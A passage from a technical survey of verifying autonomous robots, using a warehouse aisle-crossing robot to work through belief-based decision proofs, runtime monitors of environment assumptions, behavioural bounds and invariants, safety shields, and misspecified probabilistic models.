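The check can miss errors that happen before it runs. Suppose nine of the ten aisles had 8 conflicts each and the tenth, which has a blind corner, had 28. The total is still 100 conflicts in 5,000 crossings, so the pooled range again lets the robot pass everywhere. But at the tenth aisle's observed rate of 5.6%, the robot's conflict probability there would be about 0.0052. Separate 95% ranges would have shown the difference, because the tenth aisle's range starts at about 0.037 and the others end at about 0.031. Schnitzer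 and colleagues pool transitions with identical formulas before they look for contradictions, so an engineer who gave all ten aisles the same formula would get no warning.

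## The case for verifying decisions and monitoring assumptions

A calibrated model needs a probability for every transition in the forklift aisle, and a set of models needs ranges that contain the true values. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue in *Verifying autonomous systems* that any model of the real world is at best an approximation, so nobody can be sure what an action will lead to. They propose to prove that the system never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, a proof that does not depend on such a model.

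They also point out that people judge each other by this standard. A person acts safely if they consider all the information they have and competently choose the safest option they can see. The safety case for a piloted aircraft usually assumes that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, and does not examine the pilot's intentions further. Engineers can inspect software, so for an autonomous aircraft they can replace that assumption with a proof.

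### Checking every combination of beliefs

The method requires a system with a separate decision-making program, called the *agent*. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, the agent picks the destination and responds to faults, while an autopilot does the flying. Fisher and colleagues verify only the agent. They leave the autopilot to mathematical analysis and simulation, and the hardware to physical tests.

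An agent of this kind usually works with yes-or-no statements, such as "a thruster is broken", rather than exact sensor readings. Other software derives these statements from the readings, and the agent stores them as *beliefs*. Unlike the belief of a hidden Markov model, these beliefs have no probabilities attached. The agent also has goals, and the goals it is pursuing are its *intentions*. Its program consists of plans, each with a condition on the beliefs and a list of steps.

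Suppose the aisle robot has two plans. If it believes there is traffic, it waits, and if it believes a delivery is due, it crosses. Two beliefs give four combinations:

| Believes there is traffic | Believes a delivery is due | Choice if waiting has priority | Choice if crossing has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | none | none |
| no | yes | cross | cross |
| yes | no | wait | wait |
| yes | yes | wait | cross |

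The property is that the robot never starts to cross while it believes there is traffic. It holds if waiting has priority over crossing, but fails in the last row if crossing has priority. Dennis uses a similar example with four cases in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later overview with the same title as the 2013 article. She reports that wrong priorities like this are typical of the errors the method finds.

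Real agents make one decision after another, so the verifier has to check sequences of beliefs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) uses a model checker called AJPF, which runs the agent's program instead of a model of it. Whenever the program reads sensor input, AJPF tries every combination of possible inputs and follows each one separately. This is usually much slower than checking a model, but engineers verify the same program they install.

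In such a check, the environment can do anything at any time, including things that never happen in reality. Wing complained in 2001 that such an unconstrained environment makes almost every claim about outcomes false. Claims about the agent's choices can still be true, because they only concern what the agent does with the inputs it gets.

In temporal logic, the requirement changes from G ¬bad ("nothing bad ever happens") to G B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". A second formula, B(φ ⇒ F bad) ⇒ ¬I φ, means that if the agent believes achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

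The formula G B ¬bad requires the agent to believe, at every moment, that nothing bad is happening. This is stricter than the paraphrase Dennis and colleagues give, that the agent never believes that something bad happens. The difference matters if the aisle robot's sensor breaks and returns nothing, because the robot then has no belief about traffic. It could still cross under a rule that forbids crossing while it believes there is traffic, but not under a rule that allows crossing only while it believes the aisle is clear.

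### A robot searching rubble

One of the team's case studies is a robot that searches for a person buried after an earthquake. The area is a grid of three by three squares, and the robot's only perception is whether it detects a person in its current square. AJPF tried both answers each time the robot asked, and proved two properties, among others:

- If the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.
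- If the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited each of the nine squares.

Neither property guarantees that the robot finds anyone. To prove that it does, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions: the robot detects a person exactly when the two are in the same square, the robot is always in the square where it believes it is, and the person stays still. From these, a logic prover automatically derived that the robot eventually finds the person. Without the third assumption the proof fails, since the person could move into a square that the robot has already searched. This assumption is an explicit part of the theorem, so anyone who reads the result can question it, whereas in a detailed simulation model such an assumption can stay hidden in the code.

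The same approach worked on larger programs. Fisher and colleagues report a proof that a satellite which detects it is off its path forms the intention to return. Nobody could prove that the satellite always stays on its path, because a leaking fuel line can push it off. One failed proof attempt exposed a bug in which the satellite could try to fly to two places at once if a request to move elsewhere arrived while it was correcting its course.

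For an unmanned aircraft, the researchers translated three rules of the air into logic and proved that the agent follows them. One rule is to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on. For this rule, they proved that whenever the agent believes an aircraft is approaching, it also believes that its own direction is to the right. Whether the aircraft actually turns depends on the autopilot and the sensors.

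### Correct decisions on false beliefs

A correct decision based on a false belief can still cause an accident. Fisher and colleagues accept this and would call the agent "innocent". They think the public will care whether a robot caused danger knowingly or by mistake. They may be right, but a forklift driver needs protection from both kinds of danger.

The aisle robot shows that the proof does not limit how often conflicts occur. A robot that crosses as soon as its sensor reports nothing passes the decision check, but it has a conflict in about 0.54% of its crossings, above the limit of 0.3%. If someone left a cover on the lens, the sensor would never report traffic, so the robot would cross at once every time and have a conflict in about 0.73% of its crossings. The proof would still be valid, because it holds for every possible sensor.

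The reply is that verification involves two tasks, showing that the system makes correct choices given its beliefs and examining how accurate those beliefs are. The 2013 article deals only with the first.

Dennis describes later attempts to combine the parts, including one for a platoon, a line of vehicles in which each automatically follows the one ahead. With AJPF, the team proved that a vehicle never starts to join the platoon unless it believes that the leader has confirmed its request. With UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing, they proved that if a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the platoon has already opened a gap for it. Dennis concludes that no vehicle starts to join before there is a gap. Combining the two proofs also requires that a vehicle has really received the leader's confirmation whenever it believes it has.

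For a search-and-rescue rover, the team wrote a *contract* for each module, stating what the module assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They derived properties of the whole rover from these contracts. The contract for the agent that picks the next target applies to any set of positions, but Dennis notes that the AJPF proof covered only specific ones.

In the aisle, a separate analysis of sensing would need the sensor's error rates and the probabilities of traffic, which the method was meant to do without. Splitting the argument therefore does not remove the need for a probabilistic model if the requirement is a limit on conflicts. It still helps, because a new sensor requires a new analysis of sensing but leaves the decision proof intact.

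Fisher and colleagues name probability as the main subject for future work. They would like to prove that an agent never chooses an action it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options. Applied literally, this rule would keep the aisle robot waiting forever, because waiting never causes a conflict. A better rule would let the robot cross only when it calculates a probability of at most 2/19 that the aisle is busy. A model checker could confirm that the robot's program always obeys this threshold, but whether the threshold keeps conflicts below 0.3% would again depend on the table.

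### One description for the proof and the monitor

Engineers have to restrict the environment by assumption when a property would be false if the environment could do anything, or when a check would otherwise be too large to finish. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use a single description of these assumptions to generate both the environment for the proof and a runtime monitor that checks the assumptions during operation.

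The description is a *trace expression*, which defines the allowed sequences of events. The events are the agent's actions and the arrival or removal of beliefs. The basic form *e* : τ means that event *e* comes first and the remaining events follow the expression τ. Other operators offer a choice between two expressions, mix their events in any order, or require both expressions to hold. The monitor stores the current expression. If this is *e* : τ and *e* happens, the monitor replaces it with τ. The monitor reports an error if an event happens that the current expression does not allow.

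Earlier users found trace expressions hard to write, so the team added a simpler language called EAASL, which a compiler translates into trace expressions. It has three kinds of constraint:

- *When*: one belief can hold only while another does. Example: the driver accelerates only while it is safe.
- *Before*: one event must come at some point before another. Example: the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated.
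- *Cause*: an action always produces a certain belief. Example: after the command to open the mast, the rover believes that the mast is open.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on a cruise control in a motorway simulation and on a simulated version of the Mars rover Curiosity.

| | Cruise control | Mars rover |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs from the environment | 4 (16 combinations) | 8 (256 combinations) |
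| Check without constraints | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | ran out of memory |
| Check with constraints | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s | 10,438 states, 51 s |
| Monitor's average time per event | about 0.5 ms | about 0.68 ms |

The cruise-control property is that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. The property sets no deadline, so it does not guarantee that the car brakes in time.

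The original program could override the driver and brake. The team then changed it so that the driver could always override the program. The property is false for the new program in an unrestricted environment, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking. It is true under the assumption that drivers accelerate only while it is safe. In the simulation, a driver could still cause a crash by accelerating at the wrong moment. The monitor logged the violation of the assumption as soon as the driver accelerated, which correctly showed that the proof no longer applied, but logging the violation did not stop the car.

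The assumption is also less natural than it sounds, because a *when* constraint requires the second belief to last as long as the first. A driver therefore violates it if the road becomes unsafe while their foot is on the accelerator. This happens constantly in ordinary traffic, usually without harm. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a violation need not mean danger, and they leave distinguishing harmless violations from dangerous ones to later work.

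The rover patrols four points and moves its mast and arm along the way. AJPF proved that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling the first point with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually believe it is patrolling the second with its mast closed and its arm open. The proof assumes that each command to the mast and the arm succeeds. When the team made the mast fail to open, the monitor waited for the belief "mast open" and reported an error only when the rover issued its next command, to turn right by 45 degrees. Without another event, the monitor would have kept waiting, because the constraint has no time limit. Extensions of trace expressions can handle time, but EAASL does not yet use these extensions.

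Suppose the aisle robot stops on the spot whenever its sensor reports traffic, and the designer wants to prove that it finishes every crossing it starts. This is false if the sensor can report anything, because it might report traffic forever. It becomes true under the constraint "when robot believes in_aisle it does not believe traffic", and the monitor would flag any report of traffic during a crossing. Using this constraint to prove that the robot is never in the aisle while it believes there is traffic would be circular, because that property is the constraint itself and every program would pass.

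This monitor would detect danger unreliably. Suppose a robot crosses after two "clear" readings, when the aisle is busy with probability 1/13, and its sensor gives one more independent reading during the crossing. The monitor would raise an alarm in about 15% of crossings, and the aisle would be quiet in nearly two thirds of those cases. It would also miss 30% of the busy aisles, because it relies on the same sensor as the robot. In general, a monitor that receives only the agent's beliefs and actions cannot detect a false belief unless the belief conflicts with another event.

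Using one description ensures that the proof and the monitor are based on the same assumptions, if both translations are correct. Ferrando and colleagues have not proved that the generated environment matches the trace expression, and list this proof as future work.

### The weakest assumption that is enough

Engineers write EAASL constraints by hand, and may assume more than the proof needs or something that no sensor can check. Seshia and colleagues propose deriving the assumptions from the system and its requirement, which they call *introspective environment modelling*. The assumptions must be sufficient to guarantee the requirement, and the system must be able to check them efficiently while it runs. Ideally they are also the weakest such assumptions, so that they hold in as many situations as possible. If a person supervises the system, the assumptions should also be clear enough to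 explain why the system may fail to meet its requirement.

Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. The car needs distance sensors to check this requirement directly. It may also track traffic lights, the speeds of nearby vehicles and the likely intentions of their drivers. The method would look for conditions on these quantities that guarantee the minimum distance, and the car would then monitor those conditions.

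These aims can conflict, as the aisle shows. Suppose a crossing takes 8 seconds, and the requirement is that no forklift needs the robot's stretch of floor during that time. Three assumptions would each be sufficient:

| Assumption | Can the robot check it before it starts? |
|---|---|
| No forklift will reach the robot's path in the next 8 seconds | No, because it concerns the future |
| Every forklift is at least 20 metres away and drives at most 2.5 metres per second | Only in part, because a forklift may speed up later |
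| The aisle is empty and gates at both ends stay closed | Yes, if the gates are locked during the crossing |

The first assumption is the weakest, since it excludes only the crossings that would go wrong. The second is stronger, because a forklift 15 metres away might be parked. It is also much easier to monitor, although the robot must keep monitoring speeds during the crossing. The third needs the least monitoring, but it delays the forklifts at every crossing.

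If the second assumption holds throughout a crossing, there is no conflict, whatever the traffic probabilities are. The proof does not show how often the assumption holds, so it gives no limit on conflicts over a month of operation. The proof also relies on the instruments that measure distance and speed.

Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2017 that in early work they had extracted such assumptions "in simple cases", but that the method needed more research to become practical. They expected extraction to be easier while engineers are still designing the controller. They also wanted systems to actively gather data to update their environment models, so they saw monitoring as a supplement to learned models.

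### When the warning comes too late

Once an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies. Dennis lists three possible responses: log the violation for later analysis, hand control to a human operator, or enter a fail-safe mode. She does not discuss how to choose between them.

Logging is most useful during testing, when developers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. In operation, the other two responses help only if the time between the warning and the harm is long enough for the monitor to react and the system to reach a safe state.

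Stopping in the aisle is unsafe because the robot would block the forklifts' path, so it should leave by the nearer side. If it can reverse as fast as it drives forward, it is never more than 4 seconds from an edge. Suppose a detector measures each forklift's speed at the 20-metre mark. A forklift at 4 metres per second breaks the speed assumption and reaches the robot's path in 5 seconds, which leaves 1 second for the monitor and the robot to react. At 5 metres per second it arrives in 4 seconds, which leaves no time to react if the robot is in the middle of the aisle. A remote operator who needs ten seconds to take over would be too late in both cases. The monitor's half a millisecond of computing matters much less here than how early the evidence of a violation appears.

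For some assumptions, the only direct evidence of a violation is the harm that monitoring is meant to prevent. The robot that crosses after two "clear" readings meets its limit only if a crossing in a busy aisle causes a conflict with probability at most 0.027. No single event can violate this assumption, so a monitor would have to count conflicts and apply a statistical test for drift, which would give a clear result only after the conflicts had happened. A monitor based on a hidden Markov model can sometimes warn earlier by predicting violations, but it again requires accurate probabilities.

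Designers can gain time by choosing an assumption that fails well before the danger arrives. If the robot crosses only when every forklift is at least 30 metres away, and the detector moves out to the same distance, the detector provides 6 seconds of warning instead of 4 for a forklift travelling at 5 metres per second. The robot then has 2 seconds to react, but it has to wait more often before crossing.

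## Requirements as bounds on behaviour

The aisle robot's conditions on distance and speed are limits on things it can measure. In the fourth position, limits of this kind are the requirement itself. Engineers state limits that the system's behaviour has to stay within, rather than the right action for every situation, and leave the system free to decide everything else. For example, the robot may choose its route and when to cross as long as it keeps its speed below a set maximum and its distance from obstacles above a set minimum.

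### Why limits instead of instructions

Engineers build autonomous systems for situations that nobody can list in advance, so it is hard to specify every correct action. Redfield and Seto (2017), in *Verification Challenges for Autonomous Systems*, add that as requirements become more detailed, writing them soon turns into designing the system. Their example is a three-wheeled robot that has to reach a destination without driving off a cliff, using a sensor on a pole that looks down at the floor ahead. "The robot shall not fall off cliffs" is a requirement, and so is a maximum travel time, but a rule for what the robot does once it detects a cliff is already part of its control program. A panel in the Computing Research Association's workshop notes (CRA, 2020) likewise expects that requirements will have to describe wanted and unwanted behaviour precisely while leaving the system enough freedom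 to act autonomously.

The list of challenges in Redfield and Seto's chapter began at an April 2014 meeting of the Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group at the US Naval Research Laboratory. One aim the participants discussed was to express the limits on how predictable a robot's behaviour is, even if nobody can predict its specific actions. Another was to verify during operation that the robot does nothing outside "some safe cage". They also wanted to bound a system for liability purposes, because users tend to put robots to dangerous new uses.

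None of the 26 challenges that came out of this work uses the phrase "bounding box", and the phrase has no settled definition in verification. In computer vision, it means the rectangle that a program draws around an object in an image. In later slides, *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, Redfield instead writes that the military needs principles of operation that support "well-defined operational performance bounds". The idea is common enough, but a verifier has to define the box exactly before proving anything about it.

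### A box around speed and distance

The simplest kind of bound sets a separate limit on each quantity. Suppose the aisle robot must drive at no more than 2 metres per second and keep a gap of at least 2 metres to the nearest obstacle. On a graph with speed on one axis and gap on the other, the permitted states fill a rectangle. Checking whether the robot is inside it takes two comparisons.

To see whether the box keeps the robot safe, suppose that the obstacle stands still and that the robot takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the robot covers 0.5 × *v* metres before it starts to brake and *v*²/2 metres while braking. Its stopping distance in metres is therefore *d*(*v*) = 0.5 × *v* + *v*²/2.

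| Speed | Gap | Inside the box? | Stopping distance | Can the robot stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 m | yes | 3 m | no |
| 2 m/s | 3 m | yes | 3 m | yes, just |
| 1.5 m/s | 2 m | yes | about 1.9 m | yes |
| 0.5 m/s | 1 m | no | about 0.4 m | yes |

In the first row, the robot obeys both limits and still crashes. It travels 1 metre while reacting, brakes over the remaining metre and hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. In the last row, it breaks a limit even though it is in no danger. A robot that obeyed both limits could never get close enough to a shelf to pick anything up.

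Changing the limits would fix only one of these errors. With a minimum gap of 3 metres, every state in the box is safe, but the robot has to stay even further from the shelf. With a 2-metre gap, lowering the speed limit to 1.56 metres per second also makes the box safe, but it slows the robot down in an empty hall. No pair of separate limits can express how the safe gap depends on the speed.

### Regions that the robot can stay in

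A better requirement limits speed and gap together, so that the gap is at least *d*(*v*) whenever the robot could still decide to brake. The robot may drive at 2 metres per second when it is 3 metres from an obstacle, at 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away, and at 0.5 metres per second when it is about 0.4 metres away. The permitted region has a curved edge instead of corners. Pole extension and speed are linked in the same way in Redfield and Seto's robot, because extending the pole lets it detect cliffs earlier and therefore drive faster.

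For a more complicated system, no school formula gives the region, so verifiers compute a *reachable set*, the set of all states the system could get to from a given start, allowing for everything that might vary along the way. Suppose the robot's braking varies between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second squared. From 2 metres per second, it stops within 2.7 to 3.5 metres, so it needs a gap of 3.5 metres. Exact reachable sets are often too hard to compute, so most tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. If the larger set includes no collision, the system is safe. If it includes a collision, that collision may be real or may come from the overestimate.

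An *invariant* is a region that the system, once inside, never has to leave, so verifiers who find one do not need to follow the system far into the future. While the robot brakes at exactly 1 metre per second squared, its gap and *v*²/2 both shrink at a rate of *v* metres per second, so the difference between them stays constant. If the gap is at least *v*²/2 when braking begins, it is still at least *v*²/2 when the speed reaches zero, so the robot has not touched the obstacle. The extra 0.5 × *v* in the stopping distance ensures that the robot gives the order to brake early enough.

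The aisle has an invariant too. Let *r* be the number of seconds the robot still needs to clear the aisle, and *D* the distance in metres between its path and the nearest approaching forklift. If forklifts never exceed 2.5 metres per second, then once the condition *D*/2.5 ≥ *r* holds, it continues to hold, because each second of driving lowers *r* by 1 and *D*/2.5 by at most 1. An 8-second crossing can begin with a forklift 20 metres away, and when the robot has 3 seconds left, the forklift may be as close as 7.5 metres. This crossing would violate a fixed rule that forklifts must stay at least 20 metres away throughout as soon as the forklift came any closer.

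These proofs contain no probabilities, but they depend on assumptions about the environment, such as that the floor gives the brakes enough grip and that the forklifts keep to their speed limit. If the obstacle in the first example moved towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot would need another 2.5 metres of clearance, because it takes 2.5 seconds to stop from full speed. Joint regions therefore need an environment model, but one that uses worst cases and ranges instead of frequencies.

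### Limits over time

Temporal logic turns a region into a requirement on a whole run. "The gap is always at least 2 metres" becomes G (gap ≥ 2). The notation can also permit short excursions. The formula G (gap < 2 → F≤2 speed ≤ 1) requires the robot to slow to 1 metre per second or less within two seconds whenever the gap falls below 2 metres. *Signal temporal logic* is the version for quantities that vary continuously, such as speeds and distances.

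Engineers can measure how comfortably a run satisfies such a formula as a margin. If the gap must be at least 2 metres and is 2.3 metres, the margin is 0.3 metres. For "always", the margin of a run is the smallest margin at any moment, and for "within two seconds" it is the largest in that window. When two limits apply together, the smaller margin counts. A negative margin means a violation. Slides from Toyota Research Institute of North America show two signals that satisfy the same formula, one with a margin of 5 and the other with 0.5. A yes-or-no result would not show that the second signal nearly failed. Margins in different units, such as 0.3 metres and 0.3 metres per second, are not comparable until someone decides how to scale them.

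The slides apply this approach to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. The rules define safe distances between cars and what each driver must do when the distance becomes too short. For example, if two cars drive towards each other and get too close, both should brake. The rules are therefore close to the joint region of speed and gap, with a duty that applies at its edge. They can also help decide when an automated car should not be blamed for an accident.

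A verifier needs only the recording of a run to check whether that run obeyed a formula. To prove that every future run will obey it, the verifier again needs ranges for what the environment may do, but still doesn't need probabilities.

### A cap on the probability of leaving

Planning for the worst case can slow a robot down even when conditions are good. Suppose the warehouse floor is sometimes wet, which halves the robot's braking deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, and the robot first detects obstacles at 3 metres. On a wet floor it needs 5 metres to stop from full speed. If the robot must never leave its safe region, the designer has to plan every trip for a wet floor, which limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, the robot covers 0.75 metres while reacting and 2.25 metres while braking.

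A designer who accepts a small risk would instead write P≥0.997 [G safe] for each emergency stop, where "safe" means that the robot is inside the region. The robot may then drive at 2 metres per second if no more than 3 in 1,000 emergency stops happen on a wet floor. Checking this requires knowing how often the floor is wet when the robot has to brake. Of these forms of requirement, only the cap on probability needs a probabilistic environment model, and all the earlier questions about where the numbers come from apply to it.

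For realistic systems, a model checker computes the probability from a Markov model, as it did for conflicts in the aisle. If the equations of motion are unknown, the Markov model can be built from data, as in the Gaussian-process approach of Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025).

A robot can meet each of its limits reliably and still meet all of them together less often. Suppose it has six limits and meets each one 99% of the time. If the violations never overlap, it breaks a limit 6% of the time, so the six separate figures guarantee only that it meets all the limits 94% of the time. In an eight-hour shift, that allows almost half an hour of violations, compared with about five minutes for any single limit. If the violations were independent, the joint figure would be only slightly higher, at 94.1%. It would reach 99% only if the robot always broke all six limits at the same moments,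 which might happen if a single fault caused every violation. To guarantee 99% for all six limits from separate figures, a designer needs about 99.83% for each. Alternatively, the designer can measure how often the robot meets all six at once.

Meeting a requirement 99% of the time also differs from meeting it in 99% of crossings. A robot that drives too fast for 1% of every crossing meets its speed limit 99% of the time but violates it in every crossing. Whoever writes the requirement should specify which of the two they mean.

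### The box and the operational design domain

Limits on behaviour are easy to confuse with the conditions under which they apply. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, keep the two in separate documents. Their *Operational Domain Model*, which the car industry calls the operational design domain, records the assumptions about when, where and under what conditions the system will work. Their *Safe Operating Concept* contains the requirements and constraints on the system's operation that are meant to control hazards, so a behavioural bounding box belongs there.

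In the warehouse, "the floor is dry" and "forklifts drive at most 2.5 metres per second" belong to the domain because the robot does not control them, while the required gap belongs to the box. The distinction affects who has to act when something goes wrong. If the robot drives too close to a pallet on a dry floor, it has broken its requirement and its designers have to repair it. On a wet floor, the robot can keep to every limit and still slide into the pallet, because the limits were chosen for a dry floor.

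The designer can account for water by restricting either the domain or the box. Declaring wet floors outside the domain lets the robot drive at full speed, but someone has to keep the floor dry or the robot has to recognise water. Including wet floors in the domain limits the robot to 1.5 metres per second all day. The designer therefore has to choose the size of the domain and the tightness of the box together, and a box is hard to interpret unless its domain is also stated.

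A domain also has to be detailed enough. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain includes walls and doors but not their materials, although some sensors, such as lidar, cannot detect a translucent door. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too coarse because the difference between children and adults affects safety. With too much detail, however, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse.

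Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody can list every scenario on a city street, so even a carefully described domain may contain a dangerous scenario that has no safeguard.

For this reason, the guidance also requires an argument that the system remains sufficiently safe outside its domain. Developers must show that the system recognises the boundary, manages the transition across it and follows a strategy that minimises risk once outside. The warehouse robot could, for instance, slow to 1.5 metres per second when it detects water, but this works only if it detects the water before it needs to brake.

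Separating box and domain helps with another question on Redfield and Seto's list, which is how to tell a wrong specification from a wrong environment model. If a robot causes harm while inside both its box and its domain, the limits were badly chosen. If it leaves a box that it was proved never to leave, even though the conditions of the domain held, something in the model behind the proof was wrong.

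### Loosening the limits step by step

Sometimes no controller can satisfy all the limits at once, and the designer has to decide which one to relax. Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2016) developed a systematic way to make this choice in *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance*. In their example, a domestic robot has to attend to a person with memory loss who wanders about a floor of 7 by 7 cells. One limit is the robot's maximum speed, from 1 to 6, and the other is the number of time steps it may take to serve the person, from 1 to 10.

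Choosing one value for each limit gives 60 possible specifications. A specification is weaker than another if it permits everything the other permits and more. For example, "speed 3 within 5 steps" is weaker than "speed 2 within 4 steps". Neither "speed 3 within 5 steps" nor "speed 2 within 6 steps" is weaker than the other, because the first allows a higher speed and the second allows more steps. Ordered this way, the specifications form a *lattice*, with the strictest, speed 1 within 1 step, at the top and the loosest, speed 6 within 10 steps, at the bottom.

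Morse and colleagues model the robot and the home as an MDP in which the person moves at random and the robot's moves are unspecified. For each specification, PRISM computes the highest probability of success any strategy can achieve from each possible starting state, and reports the lowest of these values. Loosening a limit cannot reduce this probability, since the robot keeps every option it had before.

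Once the designer picks a required probability, the specifications that reach it are therefore all in the lower part of the lattice. Only the strictest of them matter, because every weaker specification also passes. These strictest specifications form a frontier, along which tightening one limit means loosening the other. Because of the ordering, a designer could trace the frontier one step at a time, using at most 15 checks in this lattice instead of 60.

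The team repeated the analysis for nine starting levels of battery charge. The robot could not meet the strictest specification at any level. When the charge was above 5 units, the team found three specifications worth considering: speed 4 within 4 steps, speed 3 within 5, and speed 2 within 6. They preferred the last because a slower robot is safer. At around 4 units, they listed only the two faster options as acceptable. Each check took between 10 seconds and a minute on an ordinary PC.

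A designer can use such an analysis to see how much speed one extra time step makes up for, and where loosening a limit further brings almost no benefit. The probabilities are for the robot serving the person in time and do not measure harm. The model leaves out any move that would cause an immediate collision, and the preference for speed 2 is the team's own judgement. To compare the options on safety, the model would have to include how a faster robot can hurt people.

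The results also depend on how the model makes the person move. Morse and colleagues acknowledge that any inaccuracy in the environment model carries over to the probabilities, and that choosing those numbers takes evidence or expert knowledge. Taking the lowest value over all starting states is cautious, but it might lead a designer to reject a good specification because of one unusual start. Morse and colleagues suggest looking at the average as well.

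### Making the robot respect its limits

An invariant proves that the robot *can* stay in the safe region. Whether it does depends on its controller, and if a neural network makes the decisions, proving anything about the controller may be infeasible. Engineers can instead add a small program that overrides the controller when necessary.

One such program is a *fallback controller*, which in the example only brakes. The main controller drives until the robot is about to reach the edge of the region, then the fallback controller takes over. The engineers verify the braking and the switch between the two controllers, and do not need to verify the main controller for this requirement. Industry uses related designs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, contains outline safety arguments, including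 one for a system with a machine-learning component and a safety monitor.

A *shield* checks where each of the main controller's choices would take the robot, and substitutes another choice if the robot could no longer stay in the region afterwards. Suppose it checks every half second while the robot drives towards a pallet at 2 metres per second. At a gap of 4 metres, driving on for half a second would leave 3 metres, exactly the stopping distance, so the shield does not interfere. At 3.5 metres, driving on would leave only 2.5 metres, so the shield applies the brakes and the robot stops half a metre from the pallet. At 0.5 metres per second, the same rule lets the robot come within about 0.6 metres before the shield intervenes, which is close enough to be useful at a shelf.

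All of this relies on the stopping-distance formula. On a wet floor, the shield would still use a stopping distance of 3 metres. If it triggered the brakes at that distance, the robot would hit the pallet at about 1.4 metres per second. Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the robot overestimates the gap by half a metre, it starts to brake 2.5 metres from the pallet and hits it at 1 metre per second, even on a dry floor. In both cases the shield works as designed, but its model leads to a collision.

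The shield can allow for measurement error if the error has a known limit. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes *perception contracts*, which Sayan Mitra and his colleagues use to prove that the error of a neural network's output stays within certain bounds. If the gap estimate is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres, the robot only has to subtract 0.2 metres from each reading. Such a bound would hold only under certain conditions. The taxiway network that Watson and colleagues studied was far less accurate in the dark than in good light, and a bound established on bright images would not cover dark ones.

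The fallback action also has to be safe where the robot uses it. Braking works in front of a pallet but not in the middle of the aisle, where the robot has to drive out instead, so the aisle's invariant compares the robot's remaining time with the forklift's. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so finding a fallback for it is much harder.

Where no safe fallback exists or the worst case is too restrictive, a shield can enforce a probability bound instead. The aisle robot's rule, to cross only if the probability that the aisle is busy is at most 2/19, would work as such a shield as long as the table of probabilities is right.

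### Staying in bounds without doing the job

Critics can object that a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies every limit on speed and distance, and that one that waits forever avoids every conflict. Redfield and Seto's distinction between explicit and implicit goals strengthens this objection. Information that a robot gathers about an area is useless to its operator unless the robot delivers it, but a designer who thinks only about limits on motion could easily forget to require the delivery. Bounds may also miss harms that nobody thought to measure. For example, a speed limit does not prevent a robot from parking in front of a fire exit.

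Supporters can reply that progress is measurable too, so a designer can add it to the box. The cliff robot has a maximum travel time, and Morse and colleagues treat the time to serve the person as one of their two limits. The 2014 working group described autonomy as the freedom to do something the operator might not have done, and judged the system to have worked if it completed its mission. A box with a deadline fits this description well because it sets the result and the limits but leaves the method open.

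The reply is convincing up to a point, but adding a deadline usually makes the box depend on probabilities. Suppose the aisle robot has a perfect sensor, may cross only when the aisle is quiet, and must start to cross within ten minutes of arriving. The aisle is busy on a third of its arrivals, and a busy aisle has an 11% chance of staying busy for ten more minutes. On about 3.6% of its arrivals, the robot therefore cannot obey both limits, whatever its controller does. The strongest requirement it can meet is to start crossing by the deadline with a probability of about 96%, a figure that comes from the traffic probabilities in the table. The robot could guarantee the deadline only if someone also limited the traffic, for example if the dispatcher agreed to keep the aisle clear for one minute in every ten.

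## Whether the form of the model fits the world

According to the Markov chain, the robot that must start crossing within ten minutes meets its deadline on about 96% of its arrivals. In that chain, a busy aisle is equally likely to clear in every minute, however long it has been busy. If real traffic works differently, the model is misspecified, and the 96% may be wrong even though every entry in the table is a correct average. Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between the models engineers design with and the world where the system runs.

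The aisle models make four assumptions about form, each of which can fail: the sensor's errors are independent, durations are memoryless, the list of states is complete, and the drivers ignore the robot.

### Sensor errors that come in runs

After two "clear" readings on arrival, the robot assigns a probability of 1/13 to a busy aisle. The conflict probability is then 0.0025, so the crossing passes. But if the sensor's software produced the second "clear" by returning the stored first result instead of measuring again, the second reading adds no information, and the probability of a busy aisle stays at the 0.2 predicted after the first. The conflict probability is then 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0048, and the crossing fails.

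If the sensor repeats its last report with probability *c* and otherwise takes a new measurement, the crossing fails verification once *c* exceeds about 0.19. At that value, the sensor misses about 33% of busy minutes, compared with 30% without repetition, so checking readings one at a time would hardly reveal the problem.

Real sensors can repeat a mistake for many reasons. *PEM* (2023), a paper on virtual testing of self-driving cars, lists the object's distance, size and material, and other objects that block the view. A sensor that misses a dark forklift behind a stack of pallets may miss it again a second later, because the forklift is still just as hard to detect.

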